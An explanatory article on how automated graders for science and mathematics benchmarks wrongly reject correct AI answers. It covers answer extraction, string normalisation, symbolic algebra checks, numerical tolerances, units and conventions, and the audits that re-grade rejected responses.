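# False negatives in automated answer grading on science benchmarks, and the expert re-grading audits that find them

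## How a benchmark turns an answer into a score

A science benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how much science an AI model can do. The benchmark's creators supply the correct answer to each question, called the reference answer. The model attempts every question, and an automated grader, which may be a simple program or a second language model, decides whether each final answer matches the reference. The model's score is the share of answers that the grader accepts.

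A grader can mark a wrong answer as correct (a false positive) or a correct answer as wrong (a false negative). False negatives often occur because the answer looks different from the reference, such as a fraction in another form or a number with its unit still attached. They lower the score but cannot be detected from the score alone. Finding them takes a re-grading audit, in which specialists in the field grade the answers again.

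### One answer, step by step

*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 physics problems, from high-school exercises to Olympiad level, each with a single formula as its answer. In one of them, three identical balls of weight P sit touching on a smooth surface, tied together by a rope at the height of their centres, with a fourth identical ball resting on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a force of P/(3√2), and the rope pulls that ball back with a force of √3 T, so T = P/(3√6). This equals the reference answer, √6P/18, as multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 shows.

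Scoring starts with the prompt. PHYBench's prompt requires a step-by-step solution followed by a final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command, written as a formula in LaTeX, the typesetting code that scientists use for mathematics. Errors can begin at this stage, because the question may leave out a convention that the answer depends on, or the prompt may not state the unit or precision that the grader requires.

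The model then responds to the question. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, worked through the rope problem and gave P/(3√6), according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which had physicists re-grade six physics benchmarks. At this step a model can get the physics wrong, or it can do the work but never state the result in a form that anyone could grade. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of a data-analysis agent, the more lenient grader recognised 97% of the correct answers when a follow-up prompt had asked for the answer in a set template, and 35% without that prompt. The grader was not solely responsible for the difference, because only 16 of the 94 responses recognised only after the follow-up had originally contained a detectable number.

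The grader then has to extract the final answer from the response. PHYBench's program copies whatever is in the box and ignores the rest. Such extraction rules are brittle. In the self-tests of *Scientific Agents* (2026), one correct numeric answer fails under every variant of the grader because the rule reads only the first number it finds. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that extraction failed on 97.99% of one small model's Korean responses and 13.33% of its English ones. A better Korean procedure brought the failure rate below 15% for every model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, cites a finding that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, by up to 10 points.

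Extraction can also work well. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a human reviewer checked 1,280 items and disagreed with the extraction program on 17. Many of the items were multiple-choice, and a single letter is much easier to extract than a formula.

After extraction, PHYBench's program translates both formulas into SymPy, a Python library for algebra, simplifies each one and tests whether they are equal. It returns zero if any error occurs in formatting, conversion or computation. The rope answer got a zero. SymPy normally rewrites P/(3√6) as √6P/18 automatically, so the algebra was probably not the problem, and a failure to read the formula seems more likely.

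The verdict is 1 or 0, and the benchmark averages the verdicts over all its questions, so the rope answer counts the same as a wrong one. PHYBench also reports a partial-credit score, but its accuracy figure is all or nothing.

Some benchmarks use a single language model, called a judge, to extract the final answer from a response and compare it with the reference answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of subjects, and Scale Labs' leaderboard for it uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt could give slightly different results on edge cases, such as how precise an answer must be.

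### Model error, grader error, benchmark error

A grader's recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts, so a grader with a recall of 0.9 has a false-negative rate of 0.1. Recall varies a lot between graders, even on easy material. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested several configurations of mathematics graders on the same rewrites of reference answers, all certified as equivalent to the originals. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

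But a zero in the results need not be the grader's doing. Ansari and colleagues sort rejected answers under three labels.

- **Model error:** the question and reference are sound and the model's answer is wrong. On one question from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, and the model gave the sum of their reciprocals.
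- **Grader error:** the question and reference are sound, the model's answer is right, and the grader rejects it. The rope tension is an example.
- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the reference answer is wrong. Another *Humanity's Last Exam* question, about the apparent angles between four stars, asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The reference answer was −√2. Neither the top nor the bottom of that ratio can be negative, so −√2 is impossible; the correct value, which the model gave, is 2 − √2.

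The model was right but scored zero on the star question, as it did on the rope question. This time a better grader would not have helped, because the grader correctly found that 2 − √2 and −√2 differ. The reference was wrong and had to be fixed. The physicists therefore checked the question and reference before judging the model's answer, and a defect in either determined the label.

The way a benchmark selects its questions can make such defects more common. According to Scale Labs, a short-answer question reached human review for *Humanity's Last Exam* only if several leading models had failed it. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, but questions with wrong reference answers also pass this filter very easily, because a model that solves one correctly is marked wrong.

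The Stanford AI Lab instead sorts flaws into ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading issues. The first two are both benchmark errors in the scheme above. Its example of a grading issue is a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". Such flaws can reorder a leaderboard. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the lab's revision and second from the top after it. Human reviewers found flaws in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 93% of those flaws were grading issues.

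### Scores over several attempts

Language models give different answers on different runs, so many benchmarks ask each question k times. Mean@k is the average accuracy over the k attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of them. Suppose a benchmark has three questions and a model attempts each four times:

| Question | Verdicts on four attempts | Average | At least one correct? |
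|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 75% | yes |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 25% | yes |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | no |

The grader accepted 4 of the 12 attempts, so mean@4 is 33%. Two of the three questions have at least one accepted answer, so pass@4 is 67%. Qiu and colleagues measured a similar gap on the public PHYBench questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.7% with one attempt and 65.9% on pass@32. Mean@k is a better measure of how far a user can rely on any single answer.

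False negatives also affect the two measures differently. If a model always got a question right and a grader with a recall of 0.75 made its mistakes independently, mean@4 would average 75% on that question. Pass@4 would barely fall, because the chance of all four answers being rejected would be 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. But the mistakes aren't independent, because a model that writes P/(3√6) once will tend to write it again, and the same parser will tend to fail on it again. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grader failures on eight attempts at the same question (0 would mean independent failures, 1 identical ones), though they note that the question's difficulty may explain part of it. A row of zeros like question C's can therefore still include a correct answer, so taking the best of several attempts doesn't replace reading what the model wrote.

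### The score equation

Let p be the model's true accuracy, R the grader's recall and F its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A share p of the answers is correct, and the grader accepts R of those. The remaining 1 − p are wrong, and it accepts F of those. The measured score q is therefore

q = Rp + F(1 − p).

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the same equation for a language-model judge, using different letters. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the estimator built on this equation to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 were estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. With good estimates of R and F, one can also solve the equation for p. The equation covers only grader errors, so p here means accuracy on questions whose reference answers are sound.

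Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly (p = 0.80), and the grader accepts 75% of correct answers (R = 0.75) and no wrong ones (F = 0). The measured score is then q = 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 60 of the 80 correct ones. It rejects the other 20 along with the 20 wrong ones, so half of the answers it rejects are correct.

Setting F to zero is a fair approximation for many rule-based graders, which are programs that apply hand-written matching rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on mathematics and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, while their average recall was only 86%. The 99% figure does not measure F. If a model is nearly always right, a grader could accept a good part of its few wrong answers and still reach that figure. Gupta and Joshi report that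 one rule-based grader produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

An LLM judge can make both kinds of error. The same survey reports 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for an LLM grader on those problems. The two kinds of error partly cancel, and whether the score ends up too high or too low depends on the model's true accuracy. The score is exactly right when (1 − R)p = F(1 − p), which for this grader happens at a true accuracy of about 67%. Below that the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point with an example in which the crossover is at 75%. So even a grader that tends to be lenient will score a strong enough model too low, unless its recall is perfect.

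### Why the problem grows as models improve

With F = 0, the score falls short of the truth by (1 − R)p, which grows in step with p. What changes much faster is the make-up of the rejected pile. It contains (1 − R)p correct answers and 1 − p wrong ones, so the share of rejected answers that are in fact correct is

(1 − R)p / ((1 − R)p + 1 − p).

Here is what that comes to for a grader with R = 0.9 and a benchmark of 1,000 answers:

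| True accuracy p | Measured score q | Rejected answers | Correct among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 550 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.720 | 280 | 80 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 145 | 95 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 109 | 99 | 91% |

The grader is equally good in every row. When the model is right half the time, a researcher who reads the rejected answers will mostly find real mistakes and may reasonably conclude that the grader works well. At 95% accuracy, two in three rejected answers are correct. When F is zero, q cannot exceed R, so even a perfect model would score only 90% here. Wrong reference answers also limit scores. Scale Labs says researchers can move to a continually corrected version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026, once leading models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" of the original.

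Holding R fixed probably underestimates the grader's errors. Huang and colleagues found that recall drops as models get stronger, because the questions that only strong models can solve tend to have answers that the rules misjudge. Recall fell below 0.6 on general science questions. If R fell from 0.9 to 0.8 while p rose to 0.95, 79% of the rejected answers would be correct, compared with 66% if R stayed at 0.9.

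Even so, the last few per cent of failures shouldn't be dismissed as noise. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up subsets of fifteen benchmarks that the field considered solved, and models still made genuine mistakes on them. The formula gives the expected number of false negatives for a given R and p, but identifying which rejections are false negatives takes a person who knows the subject.

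Low scores on science benchmarks contribute to the belief that AI lags well behind specialists. On PHYBench, for example, Qiu and colleagues reported a score of 36.9% for the best model they tested and 61.9% for physics students at Peking University. If the grader rejected correct formulas, grading errors account for part of such a gap, and anyone using it to judge what AI can do in science is relying on an inaccurate number.

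## Exact-match graders: extraction, formatting and string comparison

PHYBench's grader attempts algebra, but many graders only compare text. An exact-match grader extracts the final answer from a response, normalises both it and the reference answer (puts them into a standard form, for instance by deleting spaces), and accepts the response only if the two strings are identical. This takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. But it doesn't test whether two different strings mean the same thing, so a correct answer in an unexpected form passes only if someone has already written a rule for that form.

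Grading programs often try several ways of finding the answer in turn. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes one that looks for a number after four hash marks, then a number in a box, then the words "the answer is". If all three fail, it takes the last standalone number in the response.

Normalisation rules depend on the type of answer. The grader in *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running small language models as agents, removes commas from numbers and rounds them to two decimal places. It converts short text answers to lower case and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". These text rules suit names but would corrupt formulas, because deleting the article "a" also deletes the variable *a*, and lower case makes CO (carbon monoxide) the same as Co (cobalt).

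The table below lists correct answers that a simple grader marks wrong. The grader extracts whatever follows "Answer:" and compares it with the reference, without normalising either.

| Reference | End of the response | Why it fails | Smallest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | There is no "Answer:", so the grader finds nothing | Search for a box as well |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `Answer: p = \frac{1}{2}` | The grader extracts "p =" too | Delete a leading variable and equals sign |
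| `1, 3` | `Answer: 3 and 1` | The order and separator differ | Split the answer into parts and ignore their order, if the question allows it |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `Answer: \dfrac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac` is LaTeX for the same fraction in larger type | Replace `\dfrac` with `\frac` |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `Answer: \frac{1}{2}.` | There is a full stop at the end | Delete final punctuation |
| `4` | `Answer: 4.00` | The strings differ | Convert both to numbers |
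| `\frac{1}{2}` | `Answer: one half` | Words don't match symbols | Ask for a number in the prompt, or list the accepted wordings |

### Nothing extracted, or the wrong thing

Extraction can matter more than all the later grading steps. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) compares three ways of grading the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that attempted each of 500 MATH problems eight times. The model was prompted to end with a line beginning "Answer:", but it had been trained to put final answers in a box and often left the line out.

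| How the grader finds the answer | How it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" in the last 300 characters | Normalised strings | 18.55% |
| The same, or else a box | Normalised strings | 78.15% |
| The search rules of Math-Verify, a free checking program | Algebra | 96.35% |

Adding one extraction rule raised the score by almost 60 points. Switching to Math-Verify raised it by another 18, mostly because Math-Verify recognises equivalent expressions, though its different search rules may explain a little of the gain. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number, the switch added only 2.5 points.

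A grading rule that works for one model can fail for another. After further training to shorten its responses, Qwen3-8B used simpler notation and more often wrote the "Answer:" line without a box. Its score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first grader and fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under the third. Letting Math-Verify read either format recovered 3.23 points, so most of the apparent decline came from the grader.

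Problems of this kind affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, a major public ranking that required models to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." If a response ended "So it's `\frac{1}{9}`" instead, the grader could not extract an answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-scoring all 3,751 submitted models on 1,324 hard MATH problems credited the average model with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 points. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores because they usually boxed their answers, which the old grader couldn't read. Math-Verify also fixed faults in parsing and comparison, so the average gain doesn't come from better extraction alone.

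A wrong extraction is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary wrong answer. From the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, the old leaderboard program kept only the 0. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that one checker dropped the exponent from a boxed a². According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options, takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J as a last resort. If a response ends "so I would pick the second option", the code extracts "I", which is a valid option. Most models in *ABCD* gave the expected phrase in over 95% of responses, so this last resort should rarely be used. The smallest fix is to remove it and record that extraction failed.

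A low rate of extraction failures can therefore mislead. The GSM8K program described above failed to find an answer less than 0.1% of the time, but a program that can fall back on the last number almost always finds something, whether or not it is the model's answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a test of small models on mathematics, separately counts correct answers, wrong answers, outputs from which the program could not extract an answer, and missing outputs. The last two still score zero, but readers can see how many there were.

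### Right answer, different string

Exact-match graders easily misjudge answers with several parts. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer was four number pairs, (6,3), (9,3), (9,5) and (54,5), and the grader rejected a model's answer that listed the same pairs in another order. Splitting the answer into parts and ignoring their order solves this, but the program has to split between pairs, not at every comma. Even Math-Verify can misjudge problems with several answers, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard raised scores most in the two algebra categories (by 8.27 and 6.93 points), which Hugging Face attributes to better handling of sets and matrices.

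LaTeX offers many ways to write the same expression, and a separate rule for each may not be enough. The second grader in the Qwen3 comparison replaced `\dfrac` with `\frac` and deleted `\left` and `\right`, which only set the size of brackets. It still rejected `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)` as a match for `\frac{1}{2}` because an ordinary pair of brackets remained. Deleting brackets around a single value fixes this, but they should stay around a point or an interval such as (1, 2). The Skywork team found that Math-Verify could also change a bare reference answer while parsing it, and solved this by putting the reference in a box, as the model does with its answer.

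Whitespace and punctuation mismatches are easier to repair. Deleting spaces makes `f(x) = 2 x` match `f(x)=2x`. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, rejected "2–6" because the model's answer had an en dash and the reference had a hyphen. Converting every kind of dash to a hyphen prevents this.

A grader needs to convert numeric answers to numbers before comparing them, because normalizing them with text rules is risky. A rule that deletes trailing zeros would turn 4.00 into 4, but a careless version would also turn 400 into 4. In the example from the Stanford AI Lab, the grader needs to remove the currency sign from "$4.00" before converting it. Rounding and units raise further problems, which belong in the discussion of tolerances.

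Answers in words are the hardest to match, because no list of rules can cover every phrasing. *PhysMent* (2026), a physics benchmark, has a strict grader that fails "2" when the reference is "object_2". It defines four classes of permitted difference and re-grades a failed answer as correct only if it fits one of them. *AusClinBench* changed its questions instead. Its grader had rejected "the entire limb" when the reference was `entire_limb`, and "only if clinically necessary" when it was "clinically necessary". *AusClinBench* added an explicit list of allowed answers to nine such questions and ran every model again, still with exact matching. Of 3,042 model-question pairs, the number answered incorrectly both with and without the relevant policy text fell from 168 to 77. Every model's score without the policy text rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of the improvement may be lucky guessing,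 because a list of options also makes a question easier.

### The audit of 226,000 rejected responses

Xu and colleagues measured how often these mistakes are made by Prime Verifier, a widely used grader that compares strings and also recognises some equivalent LaTeX expressions. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. They then kept every response that contained a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier had rejected, which left about 226,000.

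Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 mini, then compared each rejected answer with the question and the reference answer. An answer counted as correct only if both models accepted it. About 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) met this standard. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

The hand check matters because the prompt told the two models to look for false negatives and showed them four examples, all of them correct answers, which could have encouraged them to accept too much. But the check covered only answers that both models had accepted. Any correct answer that either model rejected was still counted as an error, so the true number of false negatives could be higher. What counts as correct also depends on how strict the standard is. One of the paper's examples of a false negative is 1.3% for a reference of 1.27%, which a physicist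 might well reject.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, but Xu and colleagues mistakenly call it a share of all responses in their abstract. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, so 87,000 is under 9% of the total. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted every response outside the 226,000, its false-negative rate would be about 10%. The rate would be higher if some of those other responses had no box or were wrong.

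Xu and colleagues had Grok 3 mini sort the false negatives into seven classes by cause. The most common was language, where the reference or the answer contained ordinary words. In one case the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Formatting was second, and differences in notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5), were third. False negatives were most frequent in a set of Chinese school problems, where more than half of the rejected answers were correct. The audit did not include responses with no box, so it does not cover the kind of extraction failure that lowered Qwen3-8B's score by nearly 60 points.

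### The audit of checker configurations

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin audited four checkers without anyone having to re-grade answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them artificial, using rules that cannot change the meaning, such as adding a full stop. Every rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false negative. The audit also included some deliberately wrong answers and produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

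The acceptance rates of 53.8% and 95.2% above aren't quite comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is said to handle. The last column below uses the paper's counts to add the other rewrites back, so all four checkers are scored on the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Checker | Accepted, within its claimed scope | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 42% |
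| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Three stages: string, number, algebra | 87.3% | 87% |
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |

The string normaliser loses its lead because it is not meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all 2,696 rewrites of those kinds. The three-stage checker accepted every rewrite it could parse and returned no verdict on the rest. A benchmark that scores a crash as zero, as PHYBench does, would still mark those answers wrong.

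Changes to whitespace or punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in the plain-expression setting. For example, both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a full stop at the end. These shares are high partly because half of all the rewrites were changes to whitespace or punctuation. The default setting rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the rewrites of sets, so sets would cause more of the failures on a benchmark where most answers are sets.

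The two audits disagree about the main cause partly because Xu and colleagues used one model's actual answers, while Xin used an artificial mixture of rewrites. Xin also excluded added phrases such as "The answer is" from the failure counts, reasoning that not every checker claims to handle them. Xu and colleagues' audit is a better guide to which causes lose a model the most points, and Xin's is better for finding the exact rule that needs repair.

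### What carries over to science

Both audits used mathematics questions. The same kinds of failure occur in science, because a missing box or a stray full stop doesn't depend on the subject, but the rates probably differ. Huang and colleagues tested a string-based grader on answers from one model. Its recall was between 0.78 and 0.92 on four mathematics datasets but only 0.35 on a general dataset that includes physics and finance. They attribute the drop to more varied and less structured answers. Two graders that could do algebra did better, but their recalls were still only 0.47 and 0.58. The study used GPT-4o's labels to determine which answers were correct, and these agreed closely with the labels of two human annotators on a sample of 200 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

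Ansari and colleagues likewise found that grader errors in physics came mainly from rule-based graders, which failed on equivalent formulas and different conventions. Science answers can also include units, and many things in science have more than one accepted name. For example, "acetic acid" and "ethanoic acid" are the same compound, but cleaning up the LaTeX will not make those strings match.

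Multiple-choice science benchmarks avoid most of this, but extraction can still fail. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching found no answer in 0.3% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's responses to ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and in 25.2% of its responses to GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. Not all of the missed answers were correct. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The Medmarks grader now accepts the option's letter, its exact text, or both together.

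### Testing a grader before use

Xin's method works on any benchmark with short answers and needs no model responses to begin with. A test might run as follows.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Write down the prompt, the extraction rules, the normalisation rules and the software version. Changing any of them can change the score.
2. **Grade the references against themselves.** Put each reference into a short made-up response in the requested format and run the whole grader on it. Every one should pass. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites a figure of about 94% for one standard evaluation program, so some failures are likely.
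3. **Rewrite each reference.** Make one change at a time: a final full stop, extra spaces, `\dfrac`, a decimal in place of an exact fraction, a different order, a word in place of a symbol. Use only changes that certainly preserve the meaning. A subject expert should decide beforehand whether rounded values and missing units count as correct.
4. **Vary the response around the answer.** Put the same answer in a box, after "Answer:" and in an ordinary closing sentence. Include other numbers earlier in the response, to catch a grader that extracts the wrong one.
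5. **Save what the grader extracted.** For each rejection, record whether the grader found nothing, found the wrong text, crashed, or found the right text and then failed to match it.
6. **Count rejections by cause.** Divide by the number of rewrites of that kind, since otherwise the most heavily tested kind will look like the worst.
7. **Make the smallest repair and run everything again, with wrong answers included.** A looser rule may let errors through. The creators of *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, tried near misses such as a number that is off by one or the wrong gene. They also tested empty lists, zeros and special characters.

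The counts show where the grader is weak, but the number of correct answers it rejects also depends on how often models use each form, which can be estimated from a sample of real responses. For example, a grader might reject 40% of correct answers that end in a full stop and 25% of exact fractions written as decimals. If 2% of the correct answers in the sample end in a full stop, the grader rejects 0.8 of every hundred correct answers for that reason. If 20% are decimals of this kind, it rejects 5 in every hundred because of the second fault, which is therefore the one to fix first.

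## Rule-based graders: symbolic algebra, tolerances, units and edit distance

No list of spelling rules can cover every correct way to write a formula or a measured quantity, so many graders instead use algebra to test whether formulas are equal, allow numbers to differ by a small margin, and convert units. PHYBench also measures how close a wrong formula is to the right one. All of these methods accept answers that a string comparison would reject, but they still reject some correct ones.

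### Symbolic equivalence

A grader that uses algebra parses the LaTeX of the reference and the model's answer into expressions that a program can manipulate. It then subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is zero, the formulas are equal. For example, if the reference is (a + b)², the answer a² + 2ab + b² passes because the difference simplifies to zero, while a² + b² fails because 2ab remains.

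PHYBench's version of this test ends with SymPy's `equals` function, which combines further simplification with numerical checks. Qiu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the function returns "true".

Some failures come from parsing. LaTeX describes how a formula looks on the page, and the same marks can mean different things. A parser might read m(g + a) as a function m evaluated at g + a, when the intended expression is a mass times a sum. If the reference answer is mg + ma, the difference between the two would not simplify to zero, and the grader would reject a correct answer. Results also depend heavily on settings. According to Gupta and Joshi, two configurations of the same mathematics library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten reference answers, all equivalent to the originals.

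Even when the parser reads both formulas correctly, they may be equal only under certain conditions. For example, √(x²) equals x if x is positive and −x if x is negative. By default SymPy allows x to be any complex number, so it won't reduce √(x²) − x to zero, and a grader could reject √(m²g²) as a match for mg. PHYBench assumes that every variable is positive, which also reduces computing time. That suits masses and lengths but fails for a negative charge q, where |q| equals −q. The program simplifies |q| to q, so it wrongly rejects −q as a match for |q|. The assumption can also cause false positives, because the program accepts x as a match for |x| even where x can have either sign.

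Simplification can also be very slow, particularly for long formulas with nested roots and trigonometric functions, so graders often need a time limit. Under a rule like PHYBench's, which gives zero for any computing error, an answer would score zero if the program ran out of time before it finished checking.

A faster computer wouldn't remove the problem completely. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether a formula equals zero everywhere. His proof covers formulas in one variable built from rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Reliable procedures exist for simpler formulas, such as ratios of polynomials, so this limit probably explains few everyday grading errors. But an algebra program must be able to stop without an answer, as `equals` sometimes does, and PHYBench treats that result as "false".

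### Testing at random points

A grader can also compare two formulas without simplifying them, by putting the same random numbers into both. If the reference is 2 sin θ cos θ and the answer is sin 2θ, both give 0.985 at θ = 0.7, while the wrong answer 2 sin θ gives 1.288. One clear disagreement at a permitted value proves that the formulas differ, but agreement at many random points is only strong evidence, not proof, that they are equal.

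This method is fast and copes with formulas that `simplify` can't handle, but it has limits of its own:

- **Impossible values.** The formula √(1 − v²/c²) has no real value if the program happens to pick a speed v greater than the speed of light c. The grader must choose values that make physical sense, or at least try again when a calculation fails.
- **Rounding.** Computers store a limited number of digits, so two equal formulas can give slightly different results. The grader has to allow a small margin, which a nearly correct formula can slip through. At a thousandth of the speed of light, the classical formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², differs from the relativistic one by less than one part in a million.
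- **Unrepresentative values.** If the program tries only positive numbers, it will never see that x and |x| differ.
- **Related variables.** *UGPhysics* (2025), a benchmark of 5,520 undergraduate physics problems, gives an example in which the reference contains hν and a correct answer contains E₂ − E₁. The question states that these are the same energy. A program that picks h, ν, E₁ and E₂ independently breaks that relation and rejects the answer.

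Simplification fails on the last example too, unless someone gives the program the extra equation. That information is in the question, which neither method uses.

### Numerical tolerance

When the answer is a number, graders usually accept anything within a set percentage of the reference. With a relative tolerance ε, an answer x matches a reference r if

|x − r| ≤ ε|r|.

*PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of competition-level problems. In one, a diver drops from a board 10 metres above the water. The speed on impact is √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height. With g = 9.8 m/s², this is exactly 14 m/s, so a 1% tolerance accepts anything from 13.86 to 14.14 m/s.

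A solver who uses g = 10, as many textbooks do, gets √200 = 14.142 m/s. The grader rejects this answer because it is 1.02% too high, but accepts the same result rounded to 14.1. The speed is proportional to the square root of g, so a 2% change in g changes the answer by about 1%. A quantity proportional to g, such as the diver's weight, would change by the full 2%. The PRISM-Physics problem avoids this by stating the value of g.

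Rounding partway through a calculation can cause a larger error, particularly before a subtraction. Suppose a question asks how much longer a fall from 10 metres takes than a fall from 9 metres. The two times are 1.4286 and 1.3553 seconds, and the difference is 0.0733 seconds. A solver who rounds both times to two decimal places gets 1.43 − 1.36 = 0.07 seconds, which is 4.5% too low. The physics is right, and whether the answer is acceptable depends on the precision the question asked for.

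A wider tolerance would accept these answers, but it would also accept more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more. That is harmless if the answer is a length in metres, but not if it is a count of quantum states, where being off by one is wrong. A relative tolerance also fails when the reference is zero, because it then allows no error at all.

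One solution is to set a separate tolerance for each question. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 71 research-level challenges for which physicists chose error margins that make physical sense. This takes far more work than applying a single percentage to every question, but how much error is acceptable depends on the quantity in question.

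### Units and conventions

To compare quantities properly, a grader has to read the unit as well as the number, check that both units measure the same kind of thing, and convert one into the other, but many graders don't do this. EvalScope's *phyx oe*, the documentation for running the PhyX physics benchmark, warns that its rule-based mode understates accuracy because equivalent answers such as 0.5 m and 50 cm don't match as strings. EvalScope uses a language model as the grader by default. Angles cause the same problem. Huang and colleagues show a rule-based checker rejecting 45° when the reference was π/4.

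Conventions are harder to handle, because the answer may not show which one the solver used. One question in *Humanity's Last Exam* asks for the force between the ends of a polymer chain. The reference answer gives the size of the attraction, 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², while GPT-5.6-Sol added a minus sign to show that the force pulls the ends together. The grader rejected the answer, and the physicist who reviewed it for Ansari and colleagues noted that the force law is "only defined up to a sign convention". *Humanity's Last Exam* uses a language model as its grader, but a symbolic algebra check would also have rejected the answer, because subtracting one formula from the other leaves twice the force rather than zero.

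Normalisation, the choice of scale for a quantity, can change an answer by a constant factor. A CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic model but doesn't say whether the model is written with Pauli matrices σ or spin operators S. Both are common, and S = σ/2. Each term of the energy is a product of two of these operators, so the energies differ by a factor of four between the two conventions.

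Many theorists also use natural units, in which constants such as the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ equal 1. The energy of a particle at rest is then m instead of mc². A grader can set c to 1 in both formulas before comparing them, but then it will also accept the wrong answer mc³.

An auditor who finds a mismatch like these should reread the question. If the question specifies one convention and the model used another, the model is wrong. If the question permits both and the answers agree after conversion, the grader is wrong. If the answer depends on a choice that the question should have specified, as in the CritPt challenge, Ansari and colleagues count the mismatch as a benchmark error.

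### Expression Edit Distance

PHYBench's partial-credit score is called the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score, and it measures how much of the formula the model got right. Equal formulas score 100. If the two still differ after simplification, the program turns each into a tree. The tree for 2L sin ωt looks like this:

```
×
├── 2
├── L
└── sin
    └── ×
        ├── ω
        └── t
```

Each number, variable, function and operation is a node. The program then finds the smallest number of changes that would turn the reference's tree into the model's, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces a node. It divides this number by the number of nodes in the reference's tree to get the relative distance r. The score is

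- 100 if r = 0,
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6,
- 0 if r is larger.

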